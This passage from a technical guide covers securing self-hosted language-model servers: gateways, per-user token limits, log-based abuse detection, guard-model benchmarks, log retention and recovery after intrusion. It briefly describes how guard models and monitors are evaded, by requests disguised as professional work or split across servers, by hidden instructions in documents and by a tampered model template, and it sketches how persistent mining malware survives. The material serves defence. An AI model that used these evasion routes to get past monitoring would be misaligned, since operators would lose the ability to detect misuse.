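    location ~ ^/api/(generate|chat|embed|tags)$ {
        proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:11434;
        proxy_set_header Host localhost:11434;
    }
    location / {
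        return 404;
    }
}
```

Staff can now generate text and see which models are available. nginx answers every other request with a 404 error, so someone with a stolen password can't delete a model or install a new one. The employee can check this by requesting a harmless path that is not on the allowed list, such as `/api/ps`, which shows the models in memory. Trying to delete a nonexistent model would be a poor test, because Ollama itself may reply that the model was not found, which could look the same as a refusal by nginx.

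| State of the server | Test request | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Docker command | From the phone: `http://203.0.113.10:11434/api/tags` | List of models |
| After blocking the port with `ufw` | The same | List of models |
| After publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 | The same | Connection refused, or a timeout |
| After publishing the port on 127.0.0.1 | On the server: `http://127.0.0.1:11434/api/tags` | List of models |
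| With nginx in front | From the phone, no password: `https://ollama.example.com/api/tags` | 401 error |
| With nginx in front | The same, with a password | List of models |
| With nginx in front | From the phone, with a password: `https://ollama.example.com/api/ps` | 404 error |
| With nginx in front | From the phone: `http://203.0.113.10:11434/api/tags` | Connection refused, or a timeout |

The employee should repeat the last test whenever somebody recreates the container, because running the standard command would reopen the port while nginx kept working normally. If the firm switches to vLLM, it will need a new list of allowed paths, and a request to `/invocations` through the gateway should return a 404 error.

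## Limiting how much each user can consume

A login keeps strangers off a model server, but anyone with a valid password or key, whether a thief or a colleague whose script is stuck in a loop, can still take up the whole machine. Commercial platforms handle both cases by capping what each account can use. An operator can do the same, as long as they base the caps on something close to the work the machine does.

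### Why counting requests is not enough

Many web services limit how many requests a user can make per minute. This works when all requests take about the same amount of computation, but requests to a language model vary enormously. A model can process a prompt's tokens together, but it has to produce an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Writing 4,000 tokens therefore takes roughly a hundred times as long as writing 40.

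Commercial prices depend on how much text a model reads and writes. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. One answer from a Gemini 4 model can be up to a million tokens long, so a single request might cost a tiny fraction of a cent or more than $15.

The cost of a request also depends on the model. Ollama's *Cloud models*, which covers the models the company runs on its own service, lists output prices from $0.24 to $15 per million tokens. Output costs about three times as much as input for one model and forty times as much for another, so no single ratio between the two applies to every model. According to Ollama's *Pricing*, the company measures subscription use mainly by time on its graphics processors, which depends on the size of the model and how long the request runs.

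An operator who serves only one model can measure each user's consumption more simply, for example by counting each input token as a fifth of an output token.

### The token bucket

The usual way to enforce such a budget is an algorithm called a token bucket. Each user has a bucket that holds a limited allowance and refills at a steady rate. The gateway works out the current level whenever a request arrives:

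```
level = min(capacity, previous level + refill rate × seconds since last update)
```

If the level is at least the amount the request needs, the gateway subtracts that amount and lets the request through. Otherwise it refuses the request or makes it wait. Over any period, a user can consume at most the capacity plus the refill rate times the length of the period. The "tokens" in the algorithm's name are units of permission, and here one unit can stand for one token of text.

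Suppose a server shared by 20 users can produce 2,000 tokens a second in total. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute per user, one user who asks for 4,000 tokens each time can still demand 240,000 tokens a minute. That is 4,000 a second, twice what the server can produce.

A token budget avoids this. The server produces 120,000 tokens a minute, so each of the 20 users can have 6,000 a minute, or 100 a second. If each user's bucket holds 6,000 tokens, a user can get one 4,000-token answer immediately, another after 20 seconds, and then one every 40 seconds.

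These budgets keep the 20 users within the server's capacity over time, but if all 20 used full buckets at once, they would create a minute's backlog. Smaller buckets would shorten the backlog, but each bucket has to be big enough for the largest request the operator wants to allow.

Equal shares also waste capacity. If only two people are working, they can together use only a tenth of it. An operator who rarely sees more than five active users could allow each user 24,000 tokens a minute and accept occasional delays.

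An answer's length is unknown when the request arrives. The gateway can reserve the maximum length from the user's budget and return what the model doesn't use, or it can deduct the actual length afterwards and let some users exceed their budgets. OpenAI lets a task finish slightly over the monthly limit for an individual ChatGPT user in an organisation. The gateway should also deduct for answers that a user abandons partway, or a program could repeatedly start long answers and disconnect without using up its budget.

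### Other caps

Charging afterwards creates another problem. A user with a little allowance left could send 60 long requests at the same moment, and the gateway would admit them all because none had yet cost anything. A cap on simultaneous requests prevents this. The operator of the 20-user server might choose these caps for each user:

| Cap | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 2 | One user taking every place on the server |
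| Output length | 4,000 tokens | An answer that goes on indefinitely |
| Context length (prompt and answer together) | 16,000 tokens | One long conversation using up the memory that others need |
| Daily use | 500,000 tokens | A faulty script or a stolen key running all night |

Without the daily cap, a user could consume 8.64 million tokens a day while staying within the limit of 6,000 a minute. The cap would stop a user running at that rate after about 83 minutes. Ollama's cloud subscriptions also combine limits that reset every five hours with weekly ones. Anthropic does the same for its subscribers and adds a monthly spending limit for those who buy extra use.

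Elzer and colleagues recorded strangers trying to exhaust their decoy servers by flooding them with input and by trying to make a model generate text without end, but they don't report how many attempts they saw.

In Ollama, `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH` sets only the default context length, which Ollama gives as 4,096 tokens, and a caller can override it by putting `num_ctx` in the request. To enforce a maximum, the gateway has to read the request body, as well as checking the password and path, and reject or change the `num_ctx` value.

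### Settings that protect the machine

Ollama and vLLM have settings that stop the machine from taking on more work than it can handle, but these limits apply to all callers together rather than to each user.

| Program | Setting | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | `OLLAMA_NUM_PARALLEL` | Requests that each model processes at once (default 1) |
| Ollama | `OLLAMA_MAX_QUEUE` | Requests waiting their turn (default 512) |
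| Ollama | `OLLAMA_MAX_LOADED_MODELS` | Models in memory at once (default 3 per graphics processor, or 3 without one) |
| vLLM | `--max-num-seqs` | Requests that the server processes together |
| vLLM | `--max-num-batched-tokens` | Tokens that the server processes in one step |
| vLLM | `--max-model-len` | Context length |

Vultr's *Concurrency tuning*, a hosting provider's guide to vLLM, describes adjusting the number of simultaneous requests and the tokens per step to get more work out of the hardware. Red Hat's *Key vLLM server arguments* recommends limiting the context length to prevent memory problems. Neither document is about sharing the server fairly among users.

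Suppose an Ollama server processes one request at a time and takes 40 seconds to answer each. If a colleague's script sends 512 requests at once, the server needs about 5.7 hours to answer them all. It answers requests in order, so anyone who joins the queue behind them may wait hours. Anyone who sends a request while the queue is full gets a 503 error. A shorter queue would reduce the wait, but the script could fill it with fewer requests.

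Switching between models can tie up a server without using many tokens. If a caller names a model that doesn't fit in memory alongside those already loaded, Ollama holds all new requests until it can load that model. Elzer and colleagues built a 52-to-54-second delay into their decoys to imitate such a switch. Two users who alternate between large models could therefore keep a server busy with loading, even if they each request only a few words at a time. The simplest solution is for the gateway to accept only requests for models that fit in memory together.

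### Limits for each user

To limit each user separately, the gateway has to identify who sent each request, so users need their own passwords or keys. In the previous section's example, the gateway is nginx, which receives the user's name with each request. It can limit how many requests each user sends and how many they have open at once, but it doesn't count tokens.

An operator can work around this by capping the size of each request. If vLLM accepts at most 2,000 tokens of context, a limit of three requests a minute holds each person to at most 6,000 tokens a minute. This rule is harsh because a one-line question counts as much as a long one.

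LiteLLM suits this job better, because an administrator can set a spending budget and per-minute limits on requests and tokens for each key. *AI Costs Tracked Per Token in OpenCost 1.121.0* (Chen, 2026) names LiteLLM and Langfuse as tools that attribute token use to users, features or teams. Langfuse records use but isn't a gateway, so it can show who is using the most but can't stop them.

LiteLLM's security record is a reason for caution. Besides the flaws that Wiz found, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a recent supply-chain attack (one that reaches users through software they install) on LiteLLM. For a team of 20 who trust each other, nginx's cruder limits may be enough.

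### Limits by network address

An operator who doesn't want to issue keys might limit usage by network address instead. That can curb a single program that keeps retrying, but it works badly against people who use many addresses.

The traffic to the Danish decoys shows how hard it would be to choose a threshold. Over 84 days, the median address sent only two requests to a decoy with fixed replies and three to a more realistic one. One address sent 63,690, but that still averages one every two minutes, far below a limit of 60 a minute. The client that sent Lenhard's decoys the same multiplication 6,408 times averaged about one request every six minutes over the four weeks. Both may have sent their requests in bursts, which a limit could have slowed.

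About 65% of the addresses in the Danish study contacted only one of the four decoys. Elzer and colleagues think that large scanning campaigns either involve few people or spread their work over different groups of addresses. Many of the quiet addresses probably belonged to unrelated scanners, so the figures don't prove that anyone was avoiding a limit. But someone with 1,000 addresses could send 60,000 requests a minute without breaking a limit of 60 a minute per address.

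The same limit can be too strict for legitimate users. Employees in one office often share a public IP address, so the gateway would treat them as one user.

### Cloud models on the owner's account

Cloud models appear on a local server's model list but run on Ollama's service, and Ollama's *Cloud* states that using them requires an account. Ollama automatically authenticates requests from a signed-in owner, so a stranger on an open server may be able to use the owner's cloud allowance while the owner's machine does almost no work.

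Rapid7 found cloud models listed on 79% of open servers but, as Cornelißen notes, did not test whether the servers were signed in. Strangers may also have added some of the entries. The Danish decoys received 282 requests to download cloud models. Each download should take only a second or two because the weights stay on Ollama's service. The 79% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many owners have an account at risk.

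How much an owner can lose depends on their plan. In April 2026, Ollama offered a free plan and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, all with usage limits, and did not yet sell extra use. A stranger could use up the allowance and lock the owner out until it reset, but could not run up a larger bill. By October, Ollama was listing prices per token, and its November documentation mentions account balances, so a stranger may now be able to spend the owner's credit too. Generating 100 tokens a second with Kimi K3, the most expensive model listed, would cost about $130 a day at the October price.

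Thieves who hijack accounts with large cloud companies can do much more damage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent bills.

An operator who needs only local models can prevent this loss by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` and restarting Ollama. Under Docker, the operator adds `-e OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` to the command that creates the container. Putting `"disable_ollama_cloud": true` in `~/.ollama/server.json` has the same effect. Ollama's log should then contain `Ollama cloud disabled: true`. The setting also turns off Ollama's web search.

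If staff need cloud models, the gateway should control who can request them and how much each person can spend. Ollama emails the account holder at 90% of the plan's limit, unless they have turned off the reminder. An unexpected email may be their first sign that someone else is using the account.

### What limits do for other people

Usage limits mainly protect the operator, but they also slow down anyone who needs a lot of text for harmful purposes. If a scam email takes 200 tokens, someone using the 20-user server's full capacity could generate 600 a minute. Someone with a stolen key limited to 6,000 tokens a minute could generate 30 a minute and would reach the daily cap after 2,500. The limits do little to stop a scammer who sends everyone the same email, because it has to be generated only once.

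The limits do very little to stop a user who sends only a few harmful requests. A 1,000-token answer uses ten seconds' worth of a user's budget, whether it contains a cake recipe or instructions for making a drug. The 19 plainly harmful prompts in the Danish study would probably have fit within any budget large enough for ordinary work.

Attack tools that run as agents are more vulnerable to limits, because they tend to send long instructions and many requests. The 140,000-character prompt that Zenity Labs received is about 35,000 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, so a 16,000-token cap on context would have blocked it. But the cap could also stop the operator's own staff from using programming assistants, whose prompts can be just as long.

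## Detecting abuse on a server one runs oneself

An operator can usually detect strangers without reading any prompts, because their IP addresses, hours of use and commands look unfamiliar. A permitted user who writes scam emails is harder to detect, because they have a valid password and may send no more requests than anyone else. The operator would have to read their prompts or the model's replies to find out what they are doing.

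### Signs of a stranger

The table lists the signs from cheapest to most expensive to check.

| Sign | How to check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown addresses | Look in the log for successful requests from addresses nobody recognises | Strangers who connect through a colleague's computer |
| Load at odd hours | Look at the hosting provider's usage graph, or record the graphics processor's activity overnight | Light use |
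| Unfamiliar models | Compare the model list with a saved copy | Strangers who only send prompts |
| Outgoing connections | Record them at the firewall and compare them with the few the server needs | Strangers who only send prompts |

Ollama's ordinary log records the time, sender's address, path and result of each request, but not the prompt. If Docker or nginx forwards the requests, Ollama may record only an internal address, so the operator should check the gateway's log instead. Scanners try every public server, so refused requests from unknown addresses are weak evidence of abuse, but a successful request to generate text from an unknown address needs investigating.

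Elzer and colleagues found that about 66% of the addresses that contacted a given decoy sent it more than one request, typically a few minutes apart. Most were active for less than a week. An operator who reads the log once a week will therefore often notice an address only after it has stopped sending requests. An automatic alert for successful requests from new addresses is faster, and it should not go off often on a server with few users.

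If someone logs in with a stolen password, the log shows a known username with an unfamiliar IP address. Staff who travel leave the same pattern, but a small operator can ask them whether they logged in.

Processor load is a weaker sign of abuse because light traffic, like that in the Danish study, would hardly show on a graph. The developer in Clark's account, who used an open server for hours at a time, would have been much easier to spot.

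To detect changes to the models, the operator can save the output of `/api/tags` while the server is in a known state and compare it with later output. The comparison should include each model's name and its digest, a code calculated from the model's contents, because the digest changes even if a stranger replaces a model and keeps the official name. A legitimate update also changes the digest, so the operator has to save the output again after each update.

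Outgoing connections take the most work to monitor because the operator first has to learn which ones are normal. A machine that only runs Ollama has little reason to contact anything except Ollama's own services and the system's update servers, so a connection to a bare IP address stands out. On a machine that also runs a website and a mail program, the same connection could easily go unnoticed.

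### Where a guard model goes

To notice misuse by permitted users, a person or a program has to read what they write. A guard model does this automatically by classifying requests or answers as allowed or not. A university with thousands of students might need one, as might a company whose website lets customers talk to a model, but five colleagues who trust each other probably don't.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe the usual arrangement, with a guard on each side of the main model:

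1. The gateway checks the user's password and sends the prompt to the guard.
2. If the guard finds nothing wrong, the gateway sends the prompt to the main model.
3. The gateway sends the finished answer to the guard, and delivers it to the user if the guard approves.

The guard only gives a verdict, and the operator decides whether the gateway blocks the request, delivers it anyway and records the verdict, or does something in between.

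The same guard model can check both prompts and answers. According to Mozilla.ai's guide *Qwen3Guard*, the model of that name judges the prompt if it receives only a prompt, and the answer if it receives both. Checking the prompt allows a harmful request to be blocked before the main model generates an answer. If the wording of a request hid its purpose, checking the answer can still catch it.

The answer check is more noticeable to users, because the gateway has to hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it. For a 4,000-token answer generated at 100 tokens a second, the wait is 40 seconds. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that checks the text as it appears, so users don't have to wait, but they may read part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it. The streaming version is also somewhat less accurate. In Qwen's own tests on answers, reproduced in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026),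 the 4-billion-parameter streaming model averaged 81.0 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines misses and false alarms, against 83.6 for the ordinary one.

Neither check covers text that the gateway doesn't send to the guard. If the main model reads a web page or document containing hidden instructions, the operator has to send that text to the guard too.

### Guards with open weights

Three lines of guard model are well known. Meta's Llama Guard uses a fixed list of harms. Its latest version, Llama Guard 4, dates from April 2025 (NVIDIA, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, 2025), and *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of guards, lists no newer one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the rules and the model reasons about them before giving a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*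 recommends it when a well-explained decision matters more than speed.

A newer guard, described in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), also follows rules written in plain language. It has only 3 billion parameters, fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and returns a score instead of a written explanation.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guards, tested 33 systems in *BELLS-O* on 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. Oblakov and colleagues, who make their own guard, tested 15 guards on Russian prompts, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, such as drugs and pharmacology. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each guard caught and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

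| Guard | Clear-cut prompts: caught / wrongly flagged | Delay | Paired Russian prompts: caught / wrongly flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% / 0.0% | 0.19 s | 92% / 3% | 0.15 s |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 92.7% / 0.7% | 0.19 s | 86% / 7% | 0.04 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% / 0.0% | 0.51 s | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% / 2.0% | 0.29 s | 62% / 7% | 0.09 s |
| Shieldstral 3B | – | – | 87% / 4% | 0.01 s |
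| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B (NVIDIA) | – | – | 90% / 9% | 0.05 s |

The delays are short compared with the time a model takes to write an answer, but they depend heavily on the setup. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on a data-centre graphics processor but reached gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4 over the internet, so their figures for those two include network time. Oblakov and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for their own guard in one configuration and 33 in another. A small operator with a gaming card should expect longer delays, especially if the guard and the main model share the card.

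Llama Guard 4 does worst in both tests. It caught only half of the 100 prompts about scams, phishing and other manipulation in *BELLS-O*, compared with 93% for the larger Qwen3Guard and 91% for gpt-oss-safeguard. That is a serious weakness for an operator worried about spam and phishing. Qwen3Guard's figures depend on treating "controversial" text as harmful. If the operator lets that text through, the larger model catches 82.3% of the harmful prompts.

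The smallest Qwen3Guard looks like a good choice for a server with little spare memory. It caught nearly as much as the largest, though it produced about twice as many false alarms on the Russian prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 seems less suitable because it flags many harmless prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that it flagged 36% of them. It did detect 76% of attacks in a small test, *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026), while the 8-billion-parameter version detected only 33%.

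The false-alarm rates are the least certain figures. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts in *BELLS-O*, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. The prompts were also easy, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and real traffic. In Young's test, the same guard wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%.

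Young also reports that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published test prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, most of which presented a harmful request as professional business. The guard may have learned to recognise the published prompts, or others like them. But some of the new prompts are hard to call harmful. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which any trainee in computer security might ask. The guard would probably do better in practice than this fall suggests, but operators still have good reason to run their own test, using a few hundred ordinary prompts that their users have agreed to share.

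### Why most flags are false

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a server handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a guard catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999.
- That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90, or about 1 in 12, are real.

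In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the guard catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is:

```
p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 as a measure. F1 depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in test sets than in real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, 80 times the rate in this example, and even then most of the cases flagged by two of its models were harmless.

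The next table uses the same traffic and 90% detection rate, with an assumed two minutes for a person to review each flag.

| False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Share that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 | 1 in 2 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 1,089 | 1 in 12 | 36 hours |
| 1.8% (Llama Guard in *HE-Guardrail*) | about 1,900 | 1 in 21 | 63 hours |
| 8.8% (Qwen3Guard in Young's test) | about 8,900 | 1 in 99 | 296 hours |

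At 1%, review would take nearly five people working full time, every day of the week. But few self-hosted servers are this busy. Twenty users who each send 50 requests a day produce 1,000 requests and, at the same rates, about 11 flags, which one person can read in 22 minutes. At Young's false-alarm rate, there would be nearly 90 flags, and a small team would soon stop spending three hours a day reading them.

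An operator who gets too many flags can raise the score at which the guard flags something, but the guard will then miss more abuse. How much more depends on the guard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares several models set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests. The paper's own guard, Iris, caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with almost the same F1 score, caught 46.6%. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. Iris also caught the most harmful answers, at 93.2%, followed by Shieldstral, which gives graded scores, at 65.7%. These are a developer's results on its own test, and most small operators could not run Iris because it needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

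A second, slower guard can check the first one's flags, much as Microsoft uses another model before its employees review anything. If the second guard confirms 90% of the real flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 181 of the 1,089 flags remain, and 81 of those are real. The improvement will probably be smaller in practice, because two guards tend to make mistakes on the same subjects. OpenAI's guard suits this job because delaying 1% of requests matters little.

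Ranking users by their number of flags may help most. If the 100,000 requests come from 2,000 people, each person gets a false flag about once every two days. If two people send all the harmful requests, each of them gets about 45 flags a day and appears at the top of the list. A nurse who asks about overdoses may appear there too, so somebody still has to read a few prompts before accusing anyone. This method does not find a person who makes one harmful request a month.

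Operators should also remeasure the false-alarm rate after any change. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that updating a model raised the false-alarm rate of one small classifier that reads the model's internal activity from 1% to 15%, although the classifier's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts barely changed. On the busy server above, a 15% rate would mean about 15,000 false flags a day. Using a set of harmless prompts to adjust the threshold restored the intended rate. A separate guard avoids this problem because it doesn't read the main model's internal activity, but a new version of the guard or a new group of users could still change its false-alarm rate.

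### What one server cannot see

A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, which leaves a guard that reads one message at a time with little evidence of harm. Pramod and colleagues took 582 such projects, typically divided into seven requests, and had a model simulate the conversations. Monitors that judged the assistant's actions did well at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but all the monitors were poor at raising an alert when it would be useful, after the first harmful step and before the user reached the goal.

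Even a good monitor can only connect requests it receives. If the user sends each of the seven requests to a different server, every operator sees one ordinary question. Commercial platforms have this problem to a lesser degree, because each sees far more traffic than a single self-hosted server and can connect accounts through payment and contact details, which most small operators don't collect. A small operator who hands out passwords in person has less need to collect them, because they know their users.

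Operators could fill part of the gap by sharing what they see, and general services for sharing suspicious network addresses already exist. AbuseIPDB is a public database where anyone can report an address or look one up. CrowdSec is a free program that finds attacks in a server's logs, and its users contribute the attackers' addresses to a common blocklist. Neither is specific to language models, but both can list the addresses of scanners that look for model servers.

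The Danish decoys indicate how much such a list could achieve. Only 8% of the addresses contacted all four decoys, and the 65% that contacted just one would have gone unrecognised even if the decoys had shared every address instantly. A worldwide list draws on many more servers and should do better, but it still can't recognise an address on its first appearance. Blocking can also shut out innocent people who share an address with an abuser or are assigned it later. An operator who has already closed the port or required a password gains little from a blocklist beyond fewer log entries.

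Address lists don't help against permitted users. To catch them, operators would have to share names, account details or prompts, and a wrong report could lock someone out of several services. Sharing digital fingerprints of harmful prompts would reveal less, but an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if the sender changes one word. Such fingerprints work for known abuse images, which people pass around unaltered, but work poorly for text that a model can rewrite in seconds.

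### What to log, and for how long

Logging everything removes the privacy that leads many people to run their own model. It may leave users worse off than before, since the person reading the logs may now be their employer. An intruder could also steal the logged prompts. Operators should therefore decide which kind of misuse they are looking for and keep only what they need to find it.

| What the operator keeps | What it helps to find | Suggested period |
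|---|---|---|
| Time, user, address, path, result and number of tokens | Strangers, stolen passwords and excessive use | 30 days |
| The guard's score and category, without the text | Users with repeated flags | 30 days |
| The text of flagged requests and answers | Whether a flag was right | 14 days, or until an investigation ends |
| All prompts and answers | Projects split across many requests | Only for a specific need that users know about |

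These periods are a matter of judgement. Thirty days is several times longer than most addresses in the Danish study stayed active, so it leaves time to reconstruct what a stranger did. Keeping only flagged text means storing about 1% of requests in the example above. The operator can then check whether the guard was right to flag them, but can't look for a pattern in the requests the guard let through.

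In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these records. User names and IP addresses generally count as personal data, and prompts often contain information about the user or somebody else. The law sets no fixed number of days. It requires the operator to:

- have a legal ground for keeping the data, which for security logs is usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the intrusion on users;
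- collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete it when the purpose ends;
- tell users what the server records, why and for how long;
- protect the records and, in most cases, let people see the data about them.

The GDPR names network security as a legitimate interest, so a short log of IP addresses is fairly easy to defend. Reading everyone's prompts is much harder to justify, particularly if they mention health, religion or other subjects the law protects more strictly. Large-scale monitoring may also require a written risk assessment beforehand. Employers often face further rules. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say over systems that can monitor staff. The GDPR does not apply to somebody who runs a server purely for their own household, and countries outside the GDPR have different rules.

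Operators can also limit who sees the text. Running the guard on their own hardware keeps prompts away from an outside moderation company. Shieldstral has to be run this way, since Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* confirms that the company offers no hosted version. The gateway can discard each prompt as soon as the guard has scored it, and replace user names in the guard's log with codes. A second person can keep the list that matches codes to names, and open it only when one code has several serious flags.

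*HE-Guardrail* describes a guard that checks prompts while they are still encrypted, using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. The operator could then check prompts without being able to read them, but only if the main model also worked on encrypted text. Computing on encrypted text is usually far slower than computing on plain text, so a small operator will get more privacy for less effort by deleting text promptly.

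## Stopping a server and recovering it after intrusion

An operator who finds an intruder on a server, or a colleague misusing it, can cut off service in several ways. Cancelling one person's key lets everyone else keep working, but it doesn't stop an intruder who got in another way. Disconnecting the machine shuts everyone out, although the intruder may still have any data they already copied.

### What keeps running after each kind of shut-off

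| What the operator cuts off | Who can do it, and how fast | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One running request | The program that sent it, or an operator who breaks its connection; seconds | New requests from the same user; tools already started |
| One user's key | Whoever manages the gateway; seconds to minutes | The answer in progress; any other key the user has |
| One model | The server's administrator; seconds | Copies under other names or on other machines |
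| The server process | The machine's administrator; seconds | Automatic restarts; every other program on the machine |
| The network connection | Whoever controls the hosting account or can unplug the cable; minutes | Programs on the machine; use of stolen keys elsewhere |
| Keys the server holds for other systems | The account holder at each system; minutes per key | Use of data already copied |

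An operator may find it hard to stop a single request. jmont-dev, who maintains a programming library for Ollama, tells a user that the program that sent a request has to cancel it. An automated answer to *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?* on vLLM's forum gives the same advice for vLLM. vLLM cancels the work when the sender disconnects, so an operator with a gateway can stop a request by breaking the connection there. The crudest way to do this is to restart the gateway, which interrupts everyone's answers.

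Pressing stop in a chat window doesn't always stop the model. According to AI SDK's *Stopping Streams*, a guide for web developers, an app on the hosting service Vercel may keep generating text after the user presses stop, unless the developer has turned on cancellation. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation* says that in Dynamo, a system for running models across several machines, the machine doing the work receives the cancellation, but the model software still has to act on it. Watching the graphics processor's load is a better way to check that the model has stopped than counting cancellations.

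A tool can keep running after the model server stops, because a separate program runs it. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the specification for MCP servers, lets a tool server ignore a cancellation request if the work has finished or can't be cancelled. If an agent has already told a mail program to send 5,000 emails, the operator has to stop the mail program or revoke its password.

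Ollama's *FAQ* describes the command `ollama stop llama3.2` only as a way to unload the model from memory. The next request loads the model again, so to withdraw it, an administrator has to delete it or make the gateway refuse requests that name it.

Killing the Ollama process may not stop the server, because the Linux service recommended in Ollama's *Linux* page restarts the program three seconds after it exits. `sudo systemctl stop ollama` keeps it off until the machine reboots, and `sudo systemctl disable ollama` keeps it from starting at boot. A Docker container run with `--restart always` also comes back after a reboot, even if somebody stopped it by hand.

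Large installations do even more to stay available. According to NVIDIA's *Graceful Shutdown*, Dynamo's machines finish their current answers before they stop, and the system can retry a failed machine's unfinished answers on healthy ones. This helps customers, but an operator who wants to stop someone misusing the system has to block new requests at the shared entrance before shutting down individual machines.

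### What to prepare

The operator first needs an inventory, because nobody can disconnect a server they have forgotten. For each server, it should list:

- the address, and the hosting account that controls it;
- the programs that run on it, and how they start;
- every key and password stored on it, and where to revoke each one;
- the databases and other systems it can reach.

A named person should have the authority to switch the server off without asking anyone. Somebody else should cover their holidays, because the wave of download tests that GreyNoise saw at the end of 2025 peaked over Christmas.

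That person also needs a way to reach the machine that doesn't depend on the model server or its gateway. SSH is enough to stop Ollama, but it doesn't work once the network is off. Most hosting companies provide a web console, which acts like a screen and keyboard plugged into the machine. The login for the hosting account must not be stored only on the server, where an intruder could read it and the operator might lose access to it.

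The responsible person needs to rehearse these steps to know whether they work. At a quiet time, they can disconnect the server, confirm from a phone that it is unreachable, and rebuild it on a fresh machine from written notes. The first attempt may well reveal a problem, such as the hosting company sending its login codes to a former employee's phone.

### Why deleting the unfamiliar model is not enough

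An unfamiliar model shows that somebody could send commands to the server. Deleting the model removes one result of those commands, but it also destroys evidence and leaves the port open.

The intruder may have taken secrets without leaving anything in the model list. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that lets a stranger read parts of Ollama's memory with three requests. The memory can contain keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, but a stolen key can still be used after the update.

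Familiar models also need checking. In the NemoClaw attack that The Hacker News reported, the attacker added instructions to the template of a model the victim already used and left the model's name unchanged.

The worst possibility is malware outside Ollama. *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (Rogue Authority, 2026), an analysis by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, describes a Linux program called the sentinel that keeps other malware running. Versions released since mid-November 2026 can also pose as a model registry. When a vulnerable Ollama server downloads the fake model, specially chosen file names cause it to write a cryptocurrency-mining library outside Ollama's model folder, so deleting the model may not remove the library.

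If the sentinel itself gets onto the machine, it is very hard to remove:

- It installs a service that restarts after one second and treats the normal stop command as an instruction to continue.
- Scheduled tasks start it at every reboot and check every five minutes that it is still running.
- It adds a line to every Python script in the user's home folder, so that running any of them starts it again.
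- With full control of the machine, it can also insert itself into Python programs that are already running.
- It locks files so that even an administrator can't delete them without unlocking them first.

The program it protects adds the attacker's SSH key and opens tunnels out of the network, so closing port 11434 would not keep the attacker out.

*Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* (Tom's Hardware) probably describes the same malware, since both versions find their control server through a poem posted online. The network company Lumen counted over 3,400 victims in a campaign it had tracked since April 2026, and most seemed to run vulnerable versions of programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Infected servers then scanned and attacked others, so an open server can harm outsiders even if nobody misuses its model. *When AI infrastructure becomes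 the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) also reports attacks on exposed AI systems that involved mining, stolen credentials and malware built to survive restarts.

If nobody can explain an unfamiliar model on a server, it makes sense to treat the server as compromised, as Rapid7 advises and Cornelißen repeats. Most unfamiliar models probably come from scanners that went no further, but an operator can't easily prove that the sentinel is absent. A small model server also takes only a few hours to rebuild, since its largest files are usually public weights.

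### The order of work

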